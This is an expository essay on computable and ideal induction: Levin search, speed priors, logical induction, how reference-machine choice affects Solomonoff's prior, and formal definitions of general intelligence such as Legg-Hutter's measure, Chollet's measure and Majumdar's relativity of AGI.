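The standard way to trade program length against running time is a search method that Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms. If we don't know which is faster on a problem, we can run both at half speed and stop when either finds an answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all programs, giving a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time. By Kraft's inequality, these fractions add up to at most 1.

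A program of ℓ bits therefore runs 2^ℓ times more slowly than it would alone. If it needs one millisecond to find and check the answer, the search reaches the answer after at most this long:

| Length of the program | Time until the search finds the answer |
| --- | --- |
| 10 bits | 1 second |
| 20 bits | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 35 years |
| 50 bits | 36,000 years |

An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in rounds, each with twice the time limit of the one before. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives Solomonoff's proof that working in rounds adds little time, because all the earlier rounds together take less time than the last. It multiplies the times in the table by at most four.

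*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that the slowdown doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If the best program's running time grows with the square of the input's length, so does Levin search's. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard Levin search is as fast as the best algorithm for every problem of this kind, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm. The table shows that this guarantees little about speed in practice.

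Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* reduces the large factor to 5. His algorithm starts from a program that solves the problem slowly and searches for proofs that some other program gives the same answers within a certain time. Meanwhile, it runs whichever program has the best proven time limit so far. But the search for proofs adds a fixed number of steps, which doubles with every extra bit in the proof. By the formula Chedid quotes, a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, would require more than 10³⁰² steps.

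Solomonoff's more practical suggestion was that a learner could store solutions to earlier problems and refer to them in new programs. Chedid thinks this idea deserves more attention. Suppose a 40-bit solution consists of two 20-bit parts, and the learner has already found both while solving easier problems. If each reference takes 5 bits, the new program has only 10 bits, and the search takes one second instead of 35 years. This is meta-learning again, and it depends on meeting suitable problems in a suitable order. *Algorithmic Information Theory* mentions practical variants by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. These rely on a carefully chosen programming language and training problems of increasing difficulty, so a person supplies much of the bias.

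Levin search needs a way to check each candidate solution by computation, as one can with a proposed factor of a number, so it does not extend to prediction. No calculation today can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather. The search can find a program that fits past data, but many other programs fit the same data, and choosing between them still requires a prior.

### The speed prior

Schmidhuber proposed a prior for prediction that penalises slow programs as well as long ones. He based it on a postulate, which *The New AI* states as follows: the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study his prior together with a simpler variant:

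S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

One speed prior divides the weight of each program p in Solomonoff's prior by t(p, x), the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. A 30-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same weight as a 40-bit program that takes a thousand.

Dividing each program's weight by its running time makes the prior computable. Programs that take more than t steps together contribute at most 1/t to the sum, so running every program for t steps gives the total to within 1/t. Solomonoff's prior has no such error bound, because a program that finishes after a billion steps counts as much as one of the same length that finishes immediately.

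By Putnam's argument, some computable sequence must defeat this predictor. The regret bound shows what kind of sequence is safe. A program with ℓ bits that takes t steps to print the data has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t, so the predictor's total loss on those data is at most ℓ + log₂ t bits. Its number of wrong guesses has the same limit. For a 100-bit program, the limit depends on how its running time grows:

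| Symbols predicted | Solomonoff's prior | Speed prior, if n symbols take n² steps | Speed prior, if n symbols take 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 140 | 1,000,100 |

If the program runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the bound is small. If the time doubles with every symbol, the bound exceeds the number of guesses and so guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for noisy sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Over n predictions, the expected extra loss is at most proportional to √(n log n). For Schmidhuber's original prior, they could prove a bound only for noiseless sources.

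The speed prior therefore gives up sources that take a lot of computation. This seems a modest and arguably sensible sacrifice, though it is still an assumption about the world. The computing time is a more serious problem. Filan and colleagues prove that neither Schmidhuber's version of the prior nor their own can be computed in polynomial time. Their upper limit is exponential in the length of the data, n, for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential for their own, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take nearly 600 years for n = 6.

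### Logical induction

A learner with limited time may have the full text of a program and still not know what the program will print. Finding out requires more thinking but no new observations. Bayesian theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, because standard probability theory doesn't allow it. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem, including the one that gives the 87,653rd digit of π.

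In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard for reasoners who learn logical facts gradually. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day the reasoner publishes prices at which anyone may buy or sell. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems.

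The traders are computer programs that may look at all prices up to the current day. Each must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements that is consistent with the theorems proved by then. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

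For example, suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. This counts as exploitation, so a logical inductor must raise the price. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is, and the prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are certain to be worth at least $10. A logical inductor must therefore keep the prices of related statements consistent with each other.

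Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Their construction starts with a single trader, whose orders must change continuously with the prices. If the trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. For example, a trader that orders 0.7 − p shares at price p does nothing at 70 cents. If a trader would buy at any price, the reasoner charges $1, and the trader can't profit. With many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the program finds a close approximation by trying one set of prices after another. The trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so it never gains more than $1 in total.

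The second part combines all polynomial-time traders into one. Each trader has a budget that limits its losses and a small weight in the combination, and traders later on the list join on later days. Together, the budgets and weights ensure that losing traders cost the combined trader at most $2, so if any trader made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too. But the reasoner chooses its prices so that the combined trader never gains more than $1, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

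Many good properties follow from this criterion. The price of every statement converges, because a trader could otherwise profit forever by buying low and selling high. The inductor learns to give high probabilities to theorems of a recognisable kind, often long before anyone proves them. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

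A logical inductor can also learn from observations. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds statements b₁, b₂ and so on that don't appear in the axioms, and uses them to represent the bits of a sequence. In the limit, the inductor gives every finite string x a probability of at least C × M(x), where M is Solomonoff's prior and C is a positive constant. Its limiting probabilities therefore satisfy Solomonoff's regret bound with a fixed number of bits added.

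This doesn't contradict Putnam, because the guarantee applies only to the limit. Using the prices on day n to predict the nth bit gives a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. There is also no way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any level below $1, a day by which the statement's price would exceed that level if the statement were a theorem. The price of a statement that isn't a theorem converges to less than $1, so it would fail to exceed some level by the calculated day. Checking for such a failure while searching for a proof would then decide whether any statement is a theorem, which no program can do.

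Logical induction thus keeps most of the breadth of universal induction but gives no useful bound on how long its prices take to become accurate. It also guards only against exploitation by polynomial-time traders, so slower methods may find patterns that the prices miss. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

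## Does universal induction do away with inductive bias?

Even if someone could compute a universal mixture, they would first have to choose a reference machine, since each one has its own prior. The invariance theorem bounds the difference between two of these priors, but the bound may be large compared with the amount of data.

Suppose the interpreters that translate between two machines are 1,000 bits long. The total losses of the two mixtures then differ by at most about 1,000 bits on any sequence. On a 500-bit sequence this bound is uninformative, because a predictor that always assigns 50% loses only 500 bits. One mixture could predict almost every bit while the other did no better than guessing, without violating the theorem.

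### Choosing a machine to suit a prediction

Suppose "print 0s forever" takes 20 bits on machine A, and "print a hundred 0s, then 1s forever" takes 40. After a hundred 0s, both programs fit the data, but the first has about a million times the weight of the second. Machine B has a built-in command for the second program, so the lengths are swapped. B's mixture therefore gives the second program about a million times the weight of the first, and predicts a 1. If the next bit is 0, B's mixture incurs a loss of about 20 bits and then recovers.

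*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* accepts that for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. Ebtekar and colleagues concede a more general point: universal priors can distribute probability over the sequences of any fixed length in any way one likes. (For a learner that also acts, a bad choice of machine can do more lasting harm.)

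The dispute depends partly on whether we fix the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, the difference per symbol shrinks towards zero. But a scientist starts with a finite set of observations, and Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the data before choosing the machines, the difference can be as large as we like.

The predictions converge with probability 1 when the data come from a computable source, but they don't converge on every sequence. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) proves that for every universal machine there is another whose predictions stay different on some sequence, correcting his earlier claim that any two such priors are asymptotically equivalent. The proof relies on a peculiar sequence that passes every effective test for randomness, so the exception may have little practical importance. Carnap's predictors still have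 a stronger guarantee, because they converge on every sequence. For example, after k 1s in n bits, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, and a more cautious predictor in the same family gives (k + 10)/(n + 20). After 700 1s in 1,000 bits, these probabilities are 0.700 and 0.696.

### The search for a natural machine

Solomonoff long regarded the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found a candidate but rejected it because it contained no prior information and he had concluded that subjectivity was desirable and even necessary.

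Others have tried to remove the choice:

- Markus Müller imagined universal machines that emulate one another at random, and looked for a stable distribution over machines that the process would settle into. As Sterkenburg recounts, no such distribution exists, and Müller concluded that no similar approach could remove the dependence completely.
- *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over the machines as well as the programs. If the average includes every universal machine, the resulting class of priors is the same as before. The arbitrary choice is now the weights on the machines.
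- *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* proposes the universe itself as the reference machine, and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This removes the choice, but a learner would need to know a lot of physics to apply it.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests reducing the problem by putting existing knowledge in front of the new data. With all of science as a prefix, even a short new sequence comes at the end of a very long one. This should usually help, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem allows two mixtures to agree on a million bits of science and then differ completely on the next 500.

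### Does Occam's razor explain the success?

Sterkenburg rejects the argument that Solomonoff's convergence theorem justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Defenders of universal induction often argue that Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs and converges to the truth for every computable source, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

One difficulty is that every prior favours simplicity in some language. A hypothesis with probability 2^(−ℓ) can have a codeword of ℓ bits, so every prior corresponds to a code in which more probable hypotheses have shorter descriptions. Suppose a prior gives f₁(x) = x a probability of 1/1,024 and gives f₂, the cubic that agrees with f₁ at 4, 8 and 11, a probability of 1/2. The corresponding code then uses ten bits for f₁ and one bit for f₂. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that "simplicity" in this sense can stand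 for any preference.

A second difficulty comes from a *representation theorem*, which Sterkenburg extended from a result by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. It shows that several constructions produce exactly the same class of priors:

- Feed fair coin tosses to a universal machine, as Solomonoff did.
- Feed it random bits from almost any other computable source, such as a biased coin.
- Take a mixture of all the predictors in Levin's larger class, with any computable positive weights.

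If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a program of ten heads has a probability of 35%, while a program of one tail has a probability of 10%. The longer program has more weight, yet with suitable machines the construction yields the same class of priors. The third construction doesn't use program length. Describing these priors in terms of short programs is therefore optional.

Sterkenburg uses the theorem to restate the argument for Occam's razor. The predictors supposedly biased towards simplicity are those that assume the data come from a source in Levin's class. The convergence theorem shows that they succeed when this assumption is true, so in his words, "we got out what we put in".

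He argues that the predictors are reliable because of *universal dominance*. A prior dominates a predictor if the probability it gives to each sequence is at least some fixed fraction of the probability the predictor gives. The proof of the regret bound uses only this property, which a mixture has whenever every competitor has positive weight. Some priors outside Solomonoff's class also have it, and they are just as reliable in the limit.

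This seems right about the limit, but the weights still matter for finite data. They add up to at most 1, so at most 1,024 predictors can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, and the bound guarantees a regret of 10 bits or less only against those. Whatever the language, all but finitely many programs must have tiny weights, so a universal mixture has to discount most long programs. But this doesn't determine which thousand programs should have the large weights, and on short sequences that choice is most of the inductive bias.

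### Neth's dilemma

Critics of universal induction object that the choice of machine is arbitrary and that the priors are uncomputable. Defenders usually answer the first objection by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate, and the second by saying that people can use computable approximations. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot give both answers at once.

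Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Another computable predictor may succeed on that sequence, in which case their predictions never converge. For example, Laplace's rule fails on alternating bits, but a predictor that tests for alternation succeeds. Likewise, two computable approximations to universal induction may disagree forever, whether they start from different machines or cut off the same calculation in different ways.

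If we accepted only approximations that are certain to converge with each other, they would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. That is an assumption about the world, which universal induction was supposed to avoid. Anyone who defends the choice of machine by appealing to convergence seems to have no answer to this dilemma. Ebtekar and colleagues instead defend the choice by asking which competitors a learner needs to worry about.

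### Meta-induction

They take this idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Schurz's *meta-induction* applies induction to prediction methods instead of directly to events. The learner observes how well each available method has done and gives more influence to the successful ones. Schurz argues that a learner can do nearly as well as the best method it has access to, whatever the world is like. Like Reichenbach, he doesn't try to show that induction will succeed.

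Sterkenburg traces the central results to the theory of prediction with expert advice, which includes the regret bound for mixtures. If one of the available methods uses a working crystal ball, the learner will come to rely on that method.

The guarantee covers only methods the learner can consult, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no others matter. A method may be *accessible* because it is simple, like "always predict 1", or because it is established, like a standard way of training neural networks. A method that contains next year's sporting results is inaccessible. It would do better than the learner, but nobody could have written it, so doing worse than it is no reason to choose differently.

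### An information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the instruction a learner needs to obtain it. One can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out, providing a compressed file, or giving a short download command to a computer with internet access. For someone who knows the play, the title is enough. The length therefore depends on what the learner already has, which they call the learner's *information vantage point*.

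A larger library isn't always more useful. The library in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book there would be about as long as the book itself, unless the librarians had put it somewhere easy to describe.

The same idea separates f₁ from f₂. An ordinary programmer can easily write a method that selects f₁ from the single observation that 4 maps to 4. To select f₂, the programmer would need all three observations or would have to put equivalent information into the program.

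In the formal version, the universal machine U has a second input tape, the *oracle*, which holds the learner's background data q. In computability theory, an oracle often supplies answers that no program could compute, but here it can be an ordinary store of data, such as a snapshot of the web. The learner's prior is

M_q(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when q is on the oracle tape and the program's bits are chosen by fair coin tosses.

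This is Solomonoff's prior, except that programs can look things up in q. If q contains a large software library, a short program can use all of it.

A learner treats data on its oracle tape differently from data it has already predicted. Suppose the data are a million 0s. A learner that has predicted them all gives the next bit almost no chance of being 1. If the 0s are only on the oracle tape, the probability it gives to a 1 stays above a fixed positive level, however many 0s there are, because its regret must stay bounded against predictors that are scored only on the new sequence. With 100 separate sequences, starting afresh on each gives a regret bound for each one, but the bound on total regret is up to 100 times as large as it would be if the learner predicted them as one continuous sequence.

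### What a rival must already know

A rival predictor has code p, which may be infinitely long and contain any data. Its probability for x, μ_p(x), is the chance that U's output begins with x when U runs p with coin tosses on the oracle tape. As before, L is total log loss, so L(M_q, x) = −log₂ M_q(x).

To measure what p reveals about x, Ebtekar and colleagues compare a learner that has only q with one that has both p and q, whose prior we can write as M_pq:

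I_q(p : x) = L(M_q, x) − L(M_pq, x).

This is the number of bits by which access to p would reduce the learner's loss. Their main theorem states that, for all p, q and x,

L(M_q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ I_q(p : x) − I_p(q : x) + c,

where c depends only on U. The left side is the learner's regret. I_p(q : x) is what the learner's data would add to the rival's code, and it can't fall below zero by more than a constant, since a program can ignore extra data. The regret is therefore at most I_q(p : x) plus a constant. A rival can win only by as much as its code already reveals about the data.

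The proof has two steps. First, a universal learner with p on its oracle tape can run the rival's code, so M_p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). The rival's loss is therefore at least L(M_p, x) minus a constant, and the regret is at most L(M_q, x) − L(M_p, x) plus that constant. Second, we subtract L(M_pq, x) from both losses, which turns the first into I_q(p : x) and the second into I_p(q : x).

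Suppose the losses on a 1,000-bit sequence are as follows:

| Information on the oracle tape | Total loss |
| --- | --- |
| The learner's data, q | 600 bits |
| The rival's code, p | 800 bits |
| Both | 550 bits |

The rival's code would save the learner 50 bits, and the learner's data would save 250 bits for a universal learner that has the rival's code. The bound on regret is 50 − 250 = −200 bits, so apart from the constant, the learner beats the rival by at least 200 bits.

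The rival's whole program counted toward the older bound, but only the parts that help to predict x count toward the new one. If the program is available online, a short download command may give the learner all of it. Any random numbers in the program that are unrelated to x add practically nothing to the new bound, even if there are infinitely many.

The same applies to the 1,000-bit interpreter. If q already contains it and a 20-bit instruction is enough to find it, the learner's extra loss compared with the other machine's mixture falls from about 1,000 bits to about 20, plus a constant. That is a useful guarantee even for a 500-bit sequence.

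A further theorem limits how much more information about x an engineer can build into a rival. If a program of r bits uses q and coin tosses to generate the rival's code, the expected value of I_q(p : x) is at most r plus a constant. It also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. If physical processes are computable, the engineer's methods of searching, combining and selecting are themselves programs, so they can't be relied on to create information about data she hasn't seen.

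### Has the bias gone?

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if q is finite, one can build it into another universal machine, V, and the prior M_q is then Solomonoff's ordinary prior for V. Formally, a vantage point is a choice of reference machine, but it is determined by the learner's situation rather than by a theorist looking for the most natural machine.

The underlying machine U still affects the constants. They suggest that people could agree on a simple U with small constants and keep their preferred languages in q. This seems workable, though it again relies on judging which machines are reasonable. The arrangement of q also matters, because data at a convenient address take less code to reach.

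Suppose two learners have seen that 4, 8 and 11 map to themselves. The first learner's files make straight lines easy to describe, and the second's make the cubics in H₂ easy to describe. The first predicts that 0 maps to 0, and the second predicts that it maps to 9. The theorem applies equally to both. If the answer is 9, the second learner is right, and its advantage counts under the theorem as information in its files. But those files may have favoured cubics by accident, and I_q(p : x) does not distinguish a lucky bias from knowledge, because it measures how much p helps with the data that actually arrive.

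The reply therefore leaves the bias in place. It treats the bias as part of what the learner already has, and shows that the learner couldn't reliably have found a better one from there. This justifies the bias, but less strongly than a reason to expect that f(0) = 0 would. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, since they say that M_q may predict badly and claim only that no realistic alternative would be substantially better. They also prove a bound against all rivals, computable or not, for data from a computable source, but consider this bound less useful because the source may be very complex relative to anything the learner knows.

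The theorem also holds only for log loss, which rewards cautious probabilities, and not for counting wrong guesses. If each bit of a sequence is the opposite of the learner's guess, then after 1,000 bits the learner has been wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" has been right at least 500 times. Both rules are so simple that their code contains almost no information about the data, so a bound of the same form on wrong guesses would fail. The sequence is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally.

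The other limit is computing time. A method counts as accessible if a short program can find it, however long the search takes. They remark that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. M_q needs unlimited computation, so the theorem compares realistic rivals with an ideal learner that nobody can run. Neth's dilemma therefore applies again to the programs people can run, because two computable approximations to M_q may disagree forever even if they share q.

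### What would each side accept?

Ebtekar and colleagues consider a theory of induction successful if it identifies a predictor with low regret against every method the learner could have used. Their theorem meets this standard for log loss and unlimited computation. Sterkenburg asks for a universal method that is also computable, which Putnam's argument rules out. Failing that, he wants a reason to prefer some computable methods over others when data are limited, and he doubts that the ideal can supply one. He expects more from studying which assumptions a particular learner makes and which kinds of data those assumptions suit. Neth's argument adds a test for appeals to convergence, which is whether people who use different approximations eventually agree.

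A version of the theorem for learners with limited time would narrow the disagreement, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest studying accessibility under time limits. Such a theorem would have to exclude some sequences or some rival predictors, because any computable predictor can have unlimited regret against another that runs in about the same time. Sterkenburg could fairly call that exclusion an inductive bias.

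## Can generality be defined without naming a set of tasks?

Universal induction sets an ideal for learners, but it does not measure how general a particular system is. Researchers commonly test a system on a fixed set of tasks and treat the score as a measure of general ability. This practice assumes that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, an assumption that *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) separates from generality. Developers can prepare a system for any tasks they know in advance, so a high score may reveal little about how it would perform on other tasks. Several formal definitions replace the fixed set with something intended to be less arbitrary.

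### A sum over all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into a single definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To illustrate why range matters, they argued that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers modified it.

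In the formal version, an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The environment can be any rule that gives computable probabilities for what happens next. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what it observes. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate is more common, but it makes the agent ignore everything beyond some horizon, and whatever the horizon, some tasks need a longer one.

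Legg and Hutter weight the environments by simplicity, as Solomonoff weighted programs:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the environment's probabilities.

One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and each correct guess earns 1/100. In one environment the coins are fair, and in another they both always land heads. One agent always guesses 1 and another always guesses 2. A third, the learner, guesses 1 for ten rounds. If all ten rounds had the same result, it guesses that result from then on, and otherwise it keeps guessing 1. The last two columns give the weighted sum over these two environments, multiplied by 4,096 to avoid tiny fractions:

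| Agent | Reward, fair coins | Reward, always heads | Score if "always heads" takes 10 bits and "fair" 12 | Score if "always heads" takes 12 bits and "fair" 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Always guesses 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.25 | 2.0 |
| Learner | 0.50 | 0.90 | 4.10 | 2.9 |

With the first pair of lengths, the agent that always guesses 2 beats the learner because it suits the environment with the most weight. This advantage disappears as we add environments. If we add one where both coins always land tails, also with a 10-bit program, the learner's score rises to 7.7 while the other agent's stays at 4.25. But the reference machine determines the program lengths, and the table shows that changing them can reverse a ranking.

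Legg and Hutter defend the weights with another game. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and the player gets the note by answering "yes". Any sensible player will say "yes" by the thirteenth note, but, unknown to the player, that answer gets them shot. Someone who missed the pattern might survive by luck. An environment that always pays for "yes" has a shorter program than one with an exception at round 13, so it gets more weight, and the sensible player scores higher on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit, since every prior favours simplicity in some language.

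The weights also make complex environments count for very little. An environment whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits can change an agent's score by at most 2^(−1000), and a million of them can change it by less than 2^(−980). If medicine, plumbing and every other human occupation are at least that complex, an agent could fail at all of them and still outscore a human by doing slightly better in one 100-bit environment. The measure predicts performance in those occupations well only if agents that learn well in simple environments also learn well in complex ones.

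*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up results across environments assumes that the environments are comparable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. Gangloff and Hůla remark that it provides no concrete family of tasks with an explicit level of difficulty. Their own grid puzzles are such a family, but a very narrow one.

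The measure is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a continuous scale from artificial general intelligence (AGI) through superintelligence to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which by definition has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter avoid listing tasks, but they still need a class of environments and a reference machine to weight them.

### How efficiently a system learns new skills

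Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. Given enough data, a program that just looks up the most similar past situation in a table could in principle play any video game well. He also cites a real system, OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably defeated it. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

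He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, what it experienced and how much it had to generalise. The system trains on a task and produces a program for it, which then faces new situations without further help. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let K(S | y) be the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given y. The terms in the definition are then:

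- *Scope*: the tasks that we value and that the system can learn to do well enough.
- *Priors*: the fraction of S that the system's initial state supplies, (K(S) − K(S | initial system)) / K(S).
- *Experience*: the relevant information that each step of training offers and the system doesn't yet have, added up over all steps and divided by K(S).
- *Generalisation difficulty*: K(S | initial system, T) / K(S), where T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. This is the fraction of S that is still missing if we have both the initial system and T.

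Leaving aside an average over possible courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over the scope.

Suppose S takes 1,000 bits, and two systems both start with 200 of them and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The quick learner absorbs the other 800 bits as they appear in training, so its priors and experience add up to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The slow learner has to see the same information several times, and each time counts as experience, for a total of 1,800 bits. Its priors and experience therefore add up to 0.2 + 1.8 = 2. If value and skill are both 1, the quick learner scores 0.4 and the slow one 0.2. A chess program whose designers had built in the whole solution would score 0 for chess, however well it played, because it would have had nothing to learn.

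Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". A new point at −0.1 is also "true". The short rule "true if x is greater than 0" fits the training data but misclassifies the new point. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one classifies it correctly. He argues that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that wasn't needed in the past.

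Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what a test should reward. Legg and Hutter mention the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, for which intelligence tests expect the answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. They take the expected answer as evidence that preferring the simplest explanation is part of intelligence. By Chollet's formula, the question adds nothing to a system's measured intelligence, because the shortest rule for the training data also gives the right next number, so the generalisation difficulty is zero. By the same formula, every system would have an intelligence of zero in a world where the shortest rule that fits was always right.

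Chollet does choose tasks, and he argues that their scope should be human-like. Human bodies can do things they didn't evolve for, such as climbing Everest and playing basketball, but they can't survive on Venus or in Jupiter's atmosphere. He thinks the human mind is general in the same limited sense. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest algorithms. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

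Chollet chose a human-like scope because any measurement needs a scope, and tasks relevant to humans are the only ones we can currently assess meaningfully. To make comparisons with people fair, his tests assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. He built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, on this basis.

This is a good argument for testing systems on human-like tasks but a weaker one for building humans into the definition, because his formula works with any scope and any assignment of values. The formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) presents a computable version, the g-index. The system under test receives a task in English and writes a program by connecting ready-made components.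 The score depends on how closely this program resembles a reference solution, and a task counts as harder to generalise to if its solution is unlike those of the training tasks. Making the measure computable required fixing a programming language and a list of tasks.

### Generality relative to a distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is generally intelligent" has no definite meaning until we specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. He defines AGI by nine conditions relative to those choices, including transfer between tasks, robustness and the ability to use tools. The most basic condition is breadth, which requires an agent to reach a given score with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from the distribution. If δ is 5%, the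 agent may fail on at most one task in twenty.

Majumdar's first theorem follows almost immediately. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another passes under a distribution that contains only the first task and fails under one that contains only the second, so whether an agent passes depends on the distribution. The same example exposes a gap in the definition. Majumdar intends the breadth condition to exclude systems that can do only one thing, but such a system satisfies it if the distribution contains only that task. The definition lacks a necessary requirement about how varied the tasks must be.

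Majumdar's more striking claim is that an arbitrarily small shift in the task distribution can destroy an agent's status as an AGI. He uses the term *cliff set* for tasks that the agent fails and that a small shift can make more common. The proof mixes one task that the agent fails into the original distribution. If this task makes up a fraction η of the new mixture, the agent fails at least that often, so it loses breadth once η exceeds the tolerance δ. With a tolerance of 5%, the theorem therefore requires a shift of more than 5 percentage points, which is not arbitrarily small.

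An agent that fails less often than the tolerance allows keeps its breadth under sufficiently small shifts. Majumdar measures a shift by the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks, and the tasks the agent fails are one such set. If the agent fails 1% of the time and the tolerance is 5%, no shift of less than 4 percentage points can take away its breadth. An agent that fails 4.99% of the time can lose its breadth after a shift of about a hundredth of a point, but only because it barely qualified. The theorem gives no reason to expect a sudden loss of breadth, but fragility is still a reasonable worry because the tasks a system meets in practice may change by much more than 4 points.

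Three other results also fall short of their wording:

- Majumdar concludes that no test of AGI can be independent of the distribution. For a finite family, his theorem shows that an agent's lowest average score under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. But this gives us a test that needs no distribution, which is to require a minimum score on every task. He dislikes worst-case tests because one perverse task can ruin the result. That may make them impractical, but they exist.
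- He claims that robustness fails if a change to the tasks makes performance drop with any positive probability. His own condition allows a drop with probability δ. If the change hurts on 1% of tasks and the tolerance is 5%, the condition still holds, and the last step of the proof works only if δ is zero.
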